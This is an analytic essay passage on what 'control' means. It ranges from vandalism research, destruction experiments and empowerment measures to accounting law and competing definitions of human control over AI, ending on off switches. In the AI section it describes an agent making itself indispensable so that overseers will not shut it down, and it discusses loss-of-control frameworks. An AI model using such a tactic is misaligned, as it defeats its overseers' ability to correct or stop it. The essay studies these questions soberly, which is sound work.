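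The psychologists Reuben Baron and Jeffrey Fisher make the same distinction about vandalism in a chapter of Lévy-Leboyer's collection. They think a sense of unfair treatment motivates most vandalism, and that how much control people feel they have determines how they respond. Those who think they can change matters use legitimate means, such as complaining or organising a protest. Those who feel somewhat less control steal or deface things to make a political point. People who feel even less control smash things out of anger or revenge, and those who feel they have none become apathetic. Baron and Fisher expect angry destruction to give people "illusory control" for a while, without changing what they were angry about.

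As support, they cite Gabriel Moser's experiment with Parisian payphones that failed to connect a call. When the phone also kept the coin, more than half of the callers kicked the booth, pulled at the receiver or did something similar, and violent acts were three times as common as when the phone returned the coin. This fits the claim about unfairness, but some callers may just have been trying to get their money out, which would make kicking the phone an attempt at real control.

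Demore, Fisher and Baron tested the theory in *Equity-Control Model as a Predictor of Vandalism Among College Students* (1988) with 30 men and 28 women taking an introductory psychology course. The students answered questions about how fairly the university treated them and how much they could do about it, then reported anonymously whether they had committed vandalism. As the theory predicted, students who felt both unfairly treated and unable to change things were the most likely to report vandalism.

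The survey covered only 58 students from one course, and it can't establish whether feeling unfairly treated and powerless came before the vandalism. Students who had damaged university property may have decided afterwards that the university deserved it, or may have come to feel powerless because it punished them. The men also felt less fairly treated and less in control than the women and committed more vandalism, so some of the pattern may reflect other differences between the sexes. Demore and his colleagues called for experiments. Taken at face value, the survey counts somewhat against the ability account's picture of the destroyer as someone in command, because students who felt they could not get what they wanted in any other way were more likely to have destroyed things.

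### Burning a stranger's money

Economists have since run many experiments in which people really can destroy something. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews those that use the "joy of destruction" game, which Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh introduced in 2009. The experimenter anonymously pairs two strangers and gives each some money. Each can destroy some of the other's money, but gains none by doing so. A meta-analysis that Jeon and Mago cite found that people destroy money about 30 per cent of the time when they have the chance, and destroy about 20 per cent of the maximum amount.

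These figures include a good deal of destruction done out of fear. In a variant where a player could pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to retaliate, nobody did so when only one of the two had this power. When both had it, the rate was 77.8 per cent. In a similar experiment, about half of the players struck first when both could strike, but only 4 per cent did when the other player was helpless. Most of those who had struck switched to a defence when the experimenters offered one. Other experiments with no threat of retaliation still found destruction rates of 11 and 15.5 per cent, so a minority of people apparently destroy for its own sake.

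A single choice to destroy does not show whether someone in this minority enjoys the act itself or the amount of damage it does. Jeon and Mago's model calls the satisfaction a person gets from the act α and the satisfaction she gets from each unit of damage β. Leaving aside fairness and revenge, she will pay a cost *c* to do damage δ if α + βδ is greater than *c*. Suppose it costs 1 to destroy 5. A person with α = 2 and β = 0 will do it, and so will a person with α = 0 and β = 0.4, because the total is 2 for both. If the same payment destroyed only 1, the first person would still pay, but the second would not, because her total would be only 0.4. The second person cares about how much difference she makes, which is closer to an interest in control.

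Some researchers think the motive for destruction is a wish to influence what happens to other people, for better or worse. This would explain why the same people can be both destructive and generous. In a field experiment with herders in Namibia, 16 per cent of those who destroyed a partner's money also gave more than the median amount to a common fund. The finding gives some support to this view, but 16 per cent is a small share, and people can be spiteful and generous for unrelated reasons.

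Abbink and Sadrieh's original experiment offers some evidence the other way. When victims knew for certain whether their partners had destroyed their money, the rate of destruction was 8.5 per cent. When a random draw might also destroy the money, so that victims could not tell who or what was responsible, the rate rose to nearly 40 per cent. The random draw also made the outcome depend less on the player's own choice, which should have made destruction less attractive to somebody who wanted control for its own sake. The most likely explanation is that players were glad of an excuse, and that any wish for control was too weak to outweigh this.

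In nearly all of these studies, people destroy, or say they would like to destroy, something that belongs to someone else, so the findings are limited evidence about a woman who burns her own piano. She has no victim to spite or stranger to fear, and she bears the loss herself. The economists' closest case is an experiment in which they described the money as the joint property of a group that included the destroyer, and destruction fell almost to zero. Allen and Greenberger did ask their thirty young men about deliberately breaking something of their own, but only as a harmless opening question to put them at ease before they talked about vandalism.

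## What is left afterwards

Whatever a woman intends when she burns her piano, and however she feels about it, she has no piano the next morning. It is tempting to conclude that she did not really control it. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Control of a thing is worth having because it helps a person get what she wants.
2. A thing that no longer exists cannot help her get anything more.
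3. So by destroying a thing, she uses up her control of it.
4. Nobody controls a thing by an act that uses up her control of it.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, at least for things that a person has some use for, but they do not support step 4. A woman with a £20 note in her purse can exercise her control of it by spending it at a shop. Nobody would say that she lost control of the note by handing it to the shopkeeper as she meant to. Burning the piano uses up the owner's control in the same way, except that nobody else receives anything. Anyone who wants to keep step 4 must therefore also defend the condition that control has to leave something behind.

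### Keeping the value and keeping the choice

The condition could mean that the thing must keep its value, or that the controller must still be able to choose what happens to it next. If the woman gives her piano to her sister, it keeps its value, but her sister now decides what happens to it. If she takes it apart and labels every piece, nobody will pay much for the pieces, but she can still rebuild it, sell the strings or burn the wood.

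Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) draws a similar distinction about damage to nature. Such damage may be irreversible because it removes flexibility people may want later, or because what they lose is different in kind from anything they could have instead. Sunstein also notes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. The woman can't get back an hour she spent practising scales any more than she can get back the burnt piano, so irreversibility alone can't be what is wrong with burning it.

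Control probably doesn't require a thing to keep its value. A person can control a worthless piano as fully as an expensive one, and she still controls hers if dropping a tray on it halves its price. The power to choose is closer to what people mean by control, but exercising control doesn't have to preserve that power. Selling a piano and giving it away are both ordinary ways of deciding what happens to it, and both end the owner's power to make further choices about it.

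### The apple and the firewood

Consumption is an even harder case for both versions of the condition. Someone eating an apple decides when to start, how fast to eat and whether to leave the core. They have about as much control over the apple as people have over anything, yet it is gone within minutes. A log burned in a stove ends as ash, just as the piano does. If control had to preserve a thing's value or its owner's choices about it, nobody could control food or fuel by using it for its purpose.

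Strahilevitz limited his definition of destroying property to durable things, which excludes cakes. That limit makes sense in a legal dispute about waste, but it does not help here, because firewood keeps for years and so is not excluded.

One reply is that eating an apple or burning a log only moves its value into the eater's body or the warm room. This covers most consumption, but a firework leaves only a memory, and a burning piano leaves at least that to anyone who enjoys watching it burn.

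A better repair requires only that the person's wider ends survive. Someone who eats an apple because she is hungry gets what she wanted, and she can buy another tomorrow. The repair also gives a sensible result for a woman who burns her piano to make room for her mother's hospital bed, because she gives up the piano for something that matters more to her.

The repair fails for people who use things badly. Suppose a castaway has one apple and no prospect of rescue for three days. He knows he should save the apple for the third day, but he eats it on the first. He has damaged his wider ends, but he decided what happened to the apple as completely as a prudent castaway would have. If he had lacked control of it, he would have an excuse, and he has none. The repair also has a problem with people who have hardly any later ends to protect. A dying woman who burns her last log to be warm on her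 last evening plainly controls the log.

So a person can exercise control of a thing without leaving anything behind, but how much control she has afterwards depends on her wider goals. A woman who burns one of her two pianos can still play in the evenings, but if she burns her only piano and cannot afford another, she can no longer achieve some of her goals. Retained value is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers have proposed ways to measure something like it.

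### Counting what she can still do

One measure comes from three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), begin with games such as Othello, in which a player with more available moves is better off on average. Counting moves is a poor measure of control in general, though, because two actions can have the same effect and one action can have different effects on different occasions. They therefore treat the world as a communication channel. The agent's actions are the message sent, and what its sensors register some steps later is the message received. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that the actions could carry into those later readings:

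empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of actions and S is the later reading. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about S. The maximum is over all probability distributions over A.

Suppose a piano has eight states that its owner can tell apart, and she can reliably produce any of them. Learning what she did then removes all uncertainty about the piano's state. That uncertainty is greatest when she is equally likely to choose each state, at log₂ 8, or 3 bits. After a fire, the piano is ash whatever she does, so only one state is possible and the uncertainty is log₂ 1, or 0 bits.

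Unreliable actions lower empowerment. A beginner who chooses between two notes and hits the wrong one a tenth of the time has about 0.53 bits of it, compared with 1 bit for someone who never misses.

The owner doesn't have to act at random to have her 3 bits. A later introduction to the subject, also called *Empowerment* (2013), explains that the probabilities that achieve the maximum are used to score an agent's situation. They don't determine what an agent trying to increase its empowerment does. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes empowerment as a measure of possibility, not reward. In the terms used here, it measures having control, so an owner who never touches her piano scores as high as one who plays it daily.

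This gives the ability account a little support. If ash is a ninth state that the owner can produce, being able to burn the piano raises her empowerment from 3 bits to log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The non-player, who can only burn her piano or leave it alone, has 1 bit. Each woman's empowerment drops to zero once her piano has burned. On this measure, being able to destroy a thing slightly increases a person's control of it until she destroys it.

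However, empowerment is sometimes a misleading measure of control, because Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that the agent can perceive. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive the result, this adds nothing to your empowerment, even though a neurosurgeon might notice it. Suppose the woman leaves her piano with a friend abroad and writes to tell him whether to keep it or burn it. He does as she asks, but she never hears from him again. She has decided what happens to the piano, but her choice adds nothing to her empowerment.

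The measure also gives full credit for options that nobody wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a robot that decides which of two sets of controls will work for a person over three steps. One set is a board of seven switches that have no bearing on anything she might want. At each step she can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, and her empowerment is 9 bits. The other set lets her reach any one of four goals, including her own, at any of the three steps, or none at all, which makes 13 histories and about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches, even though only the other controls let her get what she wants.

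They contrast empowerment with a measure that Heitzig developed with a colleague. It uses a list of goals a person might have and the probability that she would reach each one if she tried. In its simplest version, the measure is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of these probabilities. The useful controls then score log₂ 4, or 2, and the switches have the lowest score possible. This is closer to what people want from control, but the score depends on which goals are listed. A pianist who burns her piano keeps the same score if playing a waltz is not on the list.

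Destroying a dangerous machine can increase a person's empowerment. Suppose a machine with eight settings leaks so much gas that its owner can't use anything else in her workshop. If she wrecks it, she can use her other tools to produce 32 distinguishable states. Her empowerment over the machine falls from 3 bits to 0, but her empowerment in the workshop rises from 3 bits to 5. Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment for an agent's whole situation, so by their definition her empowerment rises. The figure of zero for the burnt piano is also incomplete, because it leaves out what its owner can now do with the space in her hall.

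### What an open choice is worth

Economists put a value on the loss of options. Suppose burning the piano is worth 100 to the woman because she needs the room. Keeping it for good is worth 300 if her daughter takes to the instrument and nothing if she doesn't, and the two are equally likely. In a year the woman will know which it is, and burning the piano will still be worth 100.

| What she does | Daughter plays | Daughter doesn't play | Average |
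|---|---|---|---|
| Burns it now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Keeps it for good | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Waits a year, then chooses | 300 | 100 | 200 |

If she has to commit today, she should keep the piano, which is worth 150 on average. Waiting is worth 200, so leaving the choice open adds 50. Burning the piano today leaves her 100 worse off than waiting. She loses 50 of that by picking the worse of the two commitments, and the other 50 by committing at all.

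The idea comes from work on conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about the environmental costs of an activity can be a reason to restrict it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated their model for a tract of land that someone can develop in the first period, in the second or never. Development is irreversible, and its benefits become known only at the start of the second period. Option value is the average result of making the best choice after learning the facts, minus the best average result available when choosing without them, or E[max] − max[E]. For the piano, this is 200 − 150. Option value can't be negative, because a person who learns the facts before choosing can always do what she would have done without them. It also doesn't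 depend on any dislike of risk.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines option value slightly differently, as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment. Both definitions give 50 for the piano, but they give different values if burning it is worth more today than next year. Suppose a lodger will pay well for the room, but only if he can move in this month, so that burning the piano now is worth 180. Waiting is then worth only 20 more than burning it, so the option value is 20 on the OECD's definition. It is still 50 on Fisher's, which compares waiting and learning with waiting and not learning.

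Option value measures what a choice is worth to a person, which can be nothing even when she has the choice. If the woman will know no more about her daughter next year than she does today, waiting adds nothing. Waiting also adds nothing if keeping the piano would be worth 300 in one case and 120 in the other, because she would never want to burn it. In both situations she can still burn it or keep it, as before. A stubborn woman has as much control of her piano as a woman who may change her mind, though she has less reason to pay for that control.

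If a machine is dangerous, the expected loss from waiting can exceed the value of keeping the choice open. Suppose the figures are the same as for the piano, but there is a one in ten chance that the machine will burn down the woman's house during the year, a loss of 1,000. Waiting is now worth 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 80, so she should destroy the machine today and take the 100. The OECD raises a similar difficulty about climate policy. Governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they could not get back, but the warming in the meantime may also be irreversible.

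There is little evidence on how much these lost choices matter in practice. The OECD cites a 2002 study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty about the forest's value justified conserving more of it, but option value mattered considerably less than conventional questions about what the forest was worth. A survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa suggests that lost choices can matter more. The cost of committing before learning more was over 75 per cent of what people would pay on average for better water, though the sample was only 158 people. If the Costa Rican result is typical, most of what a pianist loses in a fire is the piano itself rather than the chance to change her mind.

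### Benefit in accounting and commercial law

Accountants need to know who controls an asset to put it on the right balance sheet. The IFRS Foundation, which is responsible for international accounting standards, defines control of a resource in its *Conceptual Framework* as "the present ability to direct the use of" the resource and "obtain the economic benefits that may flow from it". A company must also be able to keep other parties from doing either.

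By this definition, a vandal who can throw a match through the window of a concert hall does not control the piano inside, because he can't direct its use or collect the ticket money. Under the ability account, he does control it.

The company that owns the hall controls the piano, even if it is about to burn the piano. Under the framework, it is enough that any benefit would go to the company, even if a benefit is unlikely or never arrives. The day before the fire, the company could still use the piano for recitals, hire it out or sell it. Its control ends when the piano is destroyed. If the piano was on the books at £8,000, the accountants remove it and record an expense of that amount.

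If the company burned £8,000 worth of heating oil over the winter, the entries would look much like those for the piano, although the oil kept an audience warm and burning the piano may have achieved nothing. The framework even covers things that a company uses up as they arrive, such as an employee's work. The right to benefit from them exists "momentarily", until the company consumes them. This is a good answer to the consumption objection, because control has to last only until the thing is gone. Destroying an asset is therefore no evidence that its owner lacked control of it.

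American commercial law defines control of digital assets such as bitcoin in a similar way. Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that states can adopt, requires a person who controls an electronic record to have the power to take "substantially all the benefit from the electronic record" (American Law Institute and National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 2022). She must also have the exclusive power to keep others from that benefit and to transfer control to someone else, and be able to identify herself as the holder of these powers. New York has enacted the same test (New York State Senate, *Control of Controllable Electronic Record*), which does not require the power to destroy the record.

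According to the official comments, "benefit" means the rights a record gives and the ways someone can use it. The benefit of a bitcoin is being able to hold, sell or spend it. If a woman erases the only copy of the private key to her bitcoin, she can no longer spend it or pass it on, so she loses control of it and nobody else gains control.

Control under the Code does not require ownership. In one example in the comments, a hacker who steals an electronic record has control of it because he has the power, though not the right, to transfer it to a buyer. A hacker who could only wipe the record would not have control. This comparison is useful for the ability account because both hackers can change what happens to the record and neither has the right to. Under the Code, the difference between them is whether they can use the record and transfer it.

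The comments also say that a person can have a power she is personally unable to exercise, for example because she holds the private key but lacks the hardware to use it. By the same reasoning, an owner who can't play her piano still controls it. That is a sensible rule for a lender deciding whether to accept the piano as security for a loan, because he needs to know who can sell it, and she can sell it without playing it. The rule is much less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the owner can play it.

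Under a further comment, the holder's powers count as exclusive even if the system that stores the record can modify or destroy it, because that risk is part of what she holds. The Code therefore allows her to have sole control of a record that something outside her power could destroy. The drafters wanted to settle which buyer or lender has the better claim to an asset, and they did not need a general theory of control.

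## What writers on AI mean by control of a system

Accountants and commercial lawyers define control to settle who holds an asset. Writers on AI worry instead that a system may do things that nobody who holds it wants, so their definitions mostly concern what it does. They disagree about how much of its behavior people must be able to decide.

We can compare them using an imaginary company whose staff can delete their AI system whenever they like but can do nothing else to it. They cannot give it instructions, correct its mistakes or change its goals. They are in the same position as the woman who can only burn her piano, and the ability account implies that they control the system. We assume for now that deletion always works.

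### Setting goals and reaching them

For Chin and colleagues, being in control means setting goals that are attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and reliably reaching them. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of states any of which would do. They call whoever sets the goal the *entity*, which may be a person, a company or a country, and whatever the entity uses to reach the goal the *system*. They think an entity needs four things to be in control:

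1. It must be able to set goals, and to change them when they become unattainable or pointless. A tourist who finds the road to the airport jammed can keep control by taking another route or, failing that, a later flight.
2. Its system needs a control loop that senses the surroundings, decides what to do and acts, over and over. A truck driver without his glasses fails at sensing, a drunk one at deciding, and one whose brakes have gone at acting.
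3. Its system needs requisite variety, meaning enough responses to deal with whatever disturbs it. A thermostat that takes the temperature once a year lacks this, however powerful the boiler.
4. The goals of the system's parts must fit the larger goal well enough. A delivery company needs drivers who want to arrive on time, but it need not care whether they also want to learn the guitar.

If the piano owner wants only to be rid of her piano, she has all of this. But suppose she wants to be rid of it because she would like a better one, which she can afford only if a dealer takes the old piano in part exchange. Chin and colleagues write f(g, s) = yes when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that will reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of g if it has such a system available. On the morning of the fire, the woman is in control of both goals, since the dealer would take her old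 piano and help her get a better one. By the evening she is rid of the old piano but has no way to get a better one. She also can't change her plan, as she could have if she had put the piano in storage.

Chin and colleagues conclude that one must always ask who is in control, and at what level. Suppose a piano belongs to a piano quartet, and the pianist burns it because she is sick of rehearsals. She has reached her goal, but the quartet, which has goals of its own, can no longer rehearse. Asking whether the piano was under control makes little sense without saying whose control and for what purpose.

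By this definition, the company's staff are in control of the goal of having no AI system, and of any goal that its absence would serve, such as keeping it away from customers' records. They are not in control of getting useful work out of it. Chin and colleagues also note that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. The judges have then lost control of their proceedings, and being able to delete one company's system would hardly help them.

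People who want very little are a problem for this definition. Chin and colleagues count an entity as in control if it sets only goals that it can reliably reach, and they let what counts as plausible and reliable depend on the goal-setter and the context. Staff who have learned to want nothing from their system except its deletion would then be in control. Dennett's definition has the same problem with a woman who wants only to burn her piano to ash. Requiring that an entity can change its goals helps only if it can also reach some of the other goals it might choose.

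### A desired set of states

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of things that AI provably cannot do or guarantee, gives a simpler definition. System A controls system B if A can influence B "to achieve A's desired subset of state space". This is close to Dennett's definition, except that the desired result may be any of several states.

Suppose an AI system has four possible states: working well, working badly, idle and deleted. There are 15 sets containing at least one of these states. The set of all four is achieved whatever anyone does, which leaves 14 that someone might try to achieve. Seven of these include *deleted*, so the staff can achieve all seven by deleting the system. With n states, deletion achieves 2^(n−1) − 1 of the 2^n − 2 sets, which is always half.

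The figure overstates how much control people have when they can only delete the system. People build AI systems to get work done, and none of the sets that require the system to be working includes *deleted*. But the exercise helps to explain why an off switch can look like control to one person and not to another. Someone who wants only to stop the system from working badly will be satisfied if it is working well, idle or deleted. Deletion therefore always gives her what she wants, but it never satisfies a colleague who needs the system to translate a contract.

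The survey adds that control in this sense is not enough for safety, because people often make unsafe choices themselves.

### Four ways to stop a car

In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020) distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under *implicit* control, it uses some common sense and pulls onto the shoulder. Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under *delegated* control, it decides without waiting for an order that a workout would be good for the passenger, and drives them to the gym.

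A piano is under something like explicit control, since it sounds whichever key the player presses, even by mistake. The company's staff have none of the four kinds of control. Each kind describes how a system responds to what people say or want, and deleting a system doesn't make it respond to either. At most, one could say that the staff have explicit control limited to a single command, which is to delete the system.

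It is odd to call the last kind control by people, and Yampolskiy himself says that the AI is in control when the car chooses the gym. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) leave it out. They also leave out explicit control, because following orders literally can be dangerous. They define loss of control as a failure of implicit or aligned control (they call aligned control "intention-based"), and they take this to mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. These two definitions do not quite match, because a car that always stops dead when told to has failed at implicit control, yet its developers can predict and steer it very well. The company's staff have lost control by either definition.

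Uuk and colleagues also describe a scheme by Stix and others that grades losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard the consequences are to interrupt. A loss is "strict" only if it is both severe and persistent. The staff are better off on this scheme, because their loss of control is at worst "bounded" as long as deletion ends the harm.

### Stopping as one part of control

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, gives the definition that best supports the claim that the staff have control. It separates three human abilities. *Comprehension* is understanding how an AI system works and what it will do, and *instruction* is conveying to it what it should do. *Control* is the ability to "retain or regain control of a situation", especially when people cannot comprehend or instruct the system in the normal way. This wording is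 circular, but the idea is clear enough from the agenda's example of unplugging the system, which overrides every other instruction. Staff who can only delete a system might therefore have control of it without comprehension or instruction. But the definition concerns control of a *situation*, and deleting a system after it has emptied the company's bank account would not recover the money.

A system can also obey every order to stop and still leave people worse off. *Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment of the subject, considers a "vigilant" person, who asks for a shutdown whenever one is needed. An agent can keep such a person from shutting it down by making itself indispensable. Suppose the company would have broken even without the system, but has since dismissed the clerks who used to do the system's work, so that deleting it would now cost £60,000. If the system wastes £50,000,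 vigilant staff will leave it running, because deleting it would cost more. They could delete it without resistance, but the company is £50,000 worse off than if they had deleted it at the start.

*Control Inversion* (2025), a study by Anthony Aguirre, makes stopping one requirement among several. Aguirre argues that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be beyond "meaningful human control", which he takes to need five properties:

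- people can comprehend the system;
- they can modify its goals;
- they can set boundaries to its behaviour;
- they can override its decisions;
- they can shut it down in an emergency.

The staff have only the last of these, so by this standard they lack meaningful control. Aguirre agrees with Kurka that people need some power to stop a system to control it, but he doesn't say they must be able to destroy it.

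His analogy for the other properties is a chief executive who gets through one working day while the company gets through fifty. The executive could still close the company down, at least on paper, but by the time they had read a report and replied to it, the decision would be weeks old. The difference in speed harms the executive's ability to direct the company much sooner than their ability to close it, because directing it takes many well-timed decisions and closing it takes one.

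The Future of Life Institute lists the study among its projects, and several members of Uuk's group also work there, so even colleagues at one organisation use the word "control" differently.

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, also lists five items, but treats them as dimensions of control that vary by degree. They are whether the thing follows one's values or instructions, how well one understands it, whether one can monitor it, how precisely and easily one can intervene, and whether one can change, update or stop it. The staff do well on half of the last dimension. Nyholm adds that control may be more or less direct, since a passenger can steer a car by talking to a chauffeur, and more or less robust, since some drivers manage only in good weather. Treating control as a matter of degree seems better than setting strict requirements, at least for ordinary cases, because hardly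 anybody understands a modern car's braking system, and it would be strange to conclude that nobody has meaningful control of a modern car.

### From the button to the reasons behind it

The phrase "meaningful human control" began with Article 36's worry about a person who presses a fire button because a computer tells them to. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to say what that person lacks. They took Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control, with its demand for responsiveness to reasons, and applied it to machines together with the people who design and use them. They proposed two conditions:

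- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- *Tracing*: it is possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person who understands what it can do and appreciates their own responsibility for it.

A person who presses the button without understanding what it sets off does not meet the tracing condition. But a weapon could meet both conditions with no one operating or watching it, if it held its fire whenever its commanders had reason to hold it and if its designers and commanders understood it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly holds that people need not approve a system's every action if limits on what it may do, automated monitoring and rehearsed responses let them constrain it when conditions change.

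A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is a useful test. According to Chin and colleagues, an Uber test vehicle detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her as she crossed the road, but it failed to classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. The car therefore did not track the most important reason to brake. Nyholm judges that the safety driver seems not to have had enough control to prevent the accident, but the ability account implies that she controlled the car, because she had a brake pedal. Tracing is harder to assess because responsibility was spread among the driver, the engineers and the company, and it is not obvious that any one of them both understood the car's limits and could act on them.

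The company's staff do slightly better than the blind button-presser, assuming they know what deletion does. But they and their system together can respond only to reasons for having no system at all. If the system is sometimes rude to customers, the staff can either put up with it or delete the system.

| Definition | Do staff who can only delete the system control it? |
|---|---|
| Chin and colleagues: setting and reliably achieving goals | Only for goals that deletion serves |
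| *Impossibility Results in AI*: bringing a system into a desired set of states | Yes, if *deleted* is in the set |
| Yampolskiy: explicit, implicit, aligned or delegated | No, or explicit control with a single command |
| Uuk and colleagues: predicting and steering | No |
| *ARCHES*: regaining control when instruction fails | Yes, if deletion ends the danger |
| *Control Inversion*: five properties | No, they have one of the five |
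| Nyholm: five dimensions | Slightly |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven: tracking and tracing | Not by being able to delete it |

### Control that resembles control of a person

Nyholm doubts the assumption, made by most of these writers, that more control is better. People admire self-control and often value it for its own sake, as the Stoics did. They also admire a gymnast's control of her body or a violinist's control of her instrument. But they condemn control over another adult, and slavery most of all. Controlling an AI system may therefore be good in itself if the system is an extension of its user's own thinking and acting, since that is a form of self-control, but it may be bad in itself if the system is a person or represents one.

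This produces what Nyholm calls a control dilemma, in which it might be unsafe not to control a very humanlike robot but wrong to control it. Nyholm is sceptical that robots will ever have minds like ours, so his objection is mainly about symbolism. Dominating a machine that looks and behaves like a woman may represent something vile even if the machine feels nothing. He advises against building humanlike robots without a very strong reason. If people do build them, he thinks they should at least control them in a way that acknowledges that doing so is distasteful.

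As Chin and colleagues report, Vacek (2023) replied that the desirable kind of control over AI is limited yet considerable. This is a good answer to the part of the dilemma that depends on *complete* control, which hardly anyone wants over a robot or a person. Considerable control over people is also often acceptable. A head teacher decides what her staff teach and when, and nobody calls this slavery. But her staff chose the job and are free to leave. A robot didn't choose its work and isn't free to leave, so the comparison helps less if the robot is a person.

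No acceptable form of control over an adult includes the power to kill them, and a head teacher's authority over the geography teacher is no exception. If an AI system were a person, the power to delete it would be the hardest part of people's control over it to defend. But by Nyholm's own dimensions, being able to stop something contributes only a little to a person's control of it, so people might give up the power to delete the system and still keep a good deal of say over what it did.

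### Whether the dispute is about the word

Two people who disagree about whether AI is controllable may mean different things by "control". Yampolskiy, who argues at length that advanced AI cannot be controlled, collected more than thirty published definitions of the control problem, ranging from keeping AI "strictly under human control" to having it do "the right thing". *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 overview, treats the first as a narrow sense of the problem and the second as a wide one. An AI system that ran the world wonderfully but ignored all orders would solve the wide problem and fail completely at the narrow one. Likewise, if a woman's sister always plays exactly what the woman would have chosen, the woman has the music she wants without controlling the piano.

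Yampolskiy's own version combines the two. He asks how humanity can "remain safely in control" while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and argues that none of his four kinds of control can provide both safety and control "with 100% certainty". His argument goes like this:

1. Explicit control fails because someone can give the order "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to follow the order.
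2. Delegated control fails because the AI decides everything. A superior adviser would have values different from ours, and would end up imposing them on us or replacing us with people who shared them.
3. Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes, so they trade safety against control without guaranteeing either.

The paradox in step 1 is real, but it shows only that no system can obey every command that can be put into words. Chin and colleagues would set it aside, because obeying a contradictory order is not a plausibly attainable goal. A pianist who can't play loudly and silently at once still controls her piano. Step 2 is close to true by definition, since Yampolskiy describes delegated control as the AI being in control.

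Step 3 matters more. It depends on the assumption that people lose whatever discretion a system gains. Nyholm's passenger is a counterexample, because a good chauffeur has plenty of discretion over lanes and gears while the passenger still decides where the car goes. Uuk and colleagues likewise hold that a system that robustly pursued its developers' objectives would remain controllable. Yampolskiy could answer that no one can be certain the chauffeur will always cooperate. That is true, but then the argument depends on the demand for certainty, not on anything peculiar to AI. Chin and colleagues accept that nobody has absolute control of anything.

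So a good part of the disagreement is about what "control" means, though less than one might think. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, divides what Yampolskiy said in an interview into eight premises, of which four are factual, two are causal, one is a forecast and only one is definitional. The definitional premise is that controlling superintelligence permanently is like building a "perpetual safety machine". Several of the others matter only if one accepts it. For instance, nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, but this is a reason to call AI uncontrollable only if control means never having a bug.

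Another of the eight premises is that a catastrophe that ends humanity allows no second attempt, which gives Yampolskiy a reason to set the standard so high. Suppose people have a 99 per cent chance of keeping a dangerous system under control each year, and that the years are independent. Their chance of going a century without a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent a year, it is about 90 per cent. Most people would call either annual figure reliable, and someone using Chin and colleagues' definition could say that people were in control in both cases. Yampolskiy would reply that a one in ten chance of extinction is not safe. They would agree about the probabilities but disagree about whether to accept the risk, which matters more than whether to call it control.

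A few of Yampolskiy's other factual claims are weak. He argues that people cannot model a superintelligent system and that Ashby showed that control requires such a model. But Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only the simplest of the best possible regulators, and the "model" in it may be only a rule for responding.

He also relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is safe. Designers can reply that they need only build one program whose safety they can establish. He concedes this in theory, but estimates a 91 per cent chance that in practice they will face an arbitrary program. He bases this figure on a machine learning conference that might draw 10,000 people and a safety workshop there that might draw 100, supposing that safety researchers are ten times as productive as the rest. But skipping a safety workshop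 does not mean that a researcher picks a program at random.

His forecast that AI systems will eventually modify themselves is harder to dismiss. If they do, what people established about a system last year may no longer be true, and they would need a way to recheck it or to prevent changes they had not approved. Whether they could do this for a system much more capable than themselves is a question about engineering and institutions, and people would still disagree about it if they stopped using the word "control".

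## Whether being able to switch AI off keeps people in control

People can usually turn an AI system off, even when they cannot establish how it will behave, and many find this reassuring. Scribner (2026), in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, quotes President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them". In a 1951 radio address, quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), Alan Turing considered keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", although he thought people should feel greatly humbled even then.

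There is a good case that an off switch keeps people in control. A person who can stop a system at any moment has the final say over what it does, because it can continue only if she tolerates it. If she notices trouble in time, she need never end up much worse off than if the system had been off all along. She doesn't have to understand how it works or predict what it will do next. Shutting a system down can also be less drastic than burning a possession, because she may be able to restart it the next day, which keeps her other options open.

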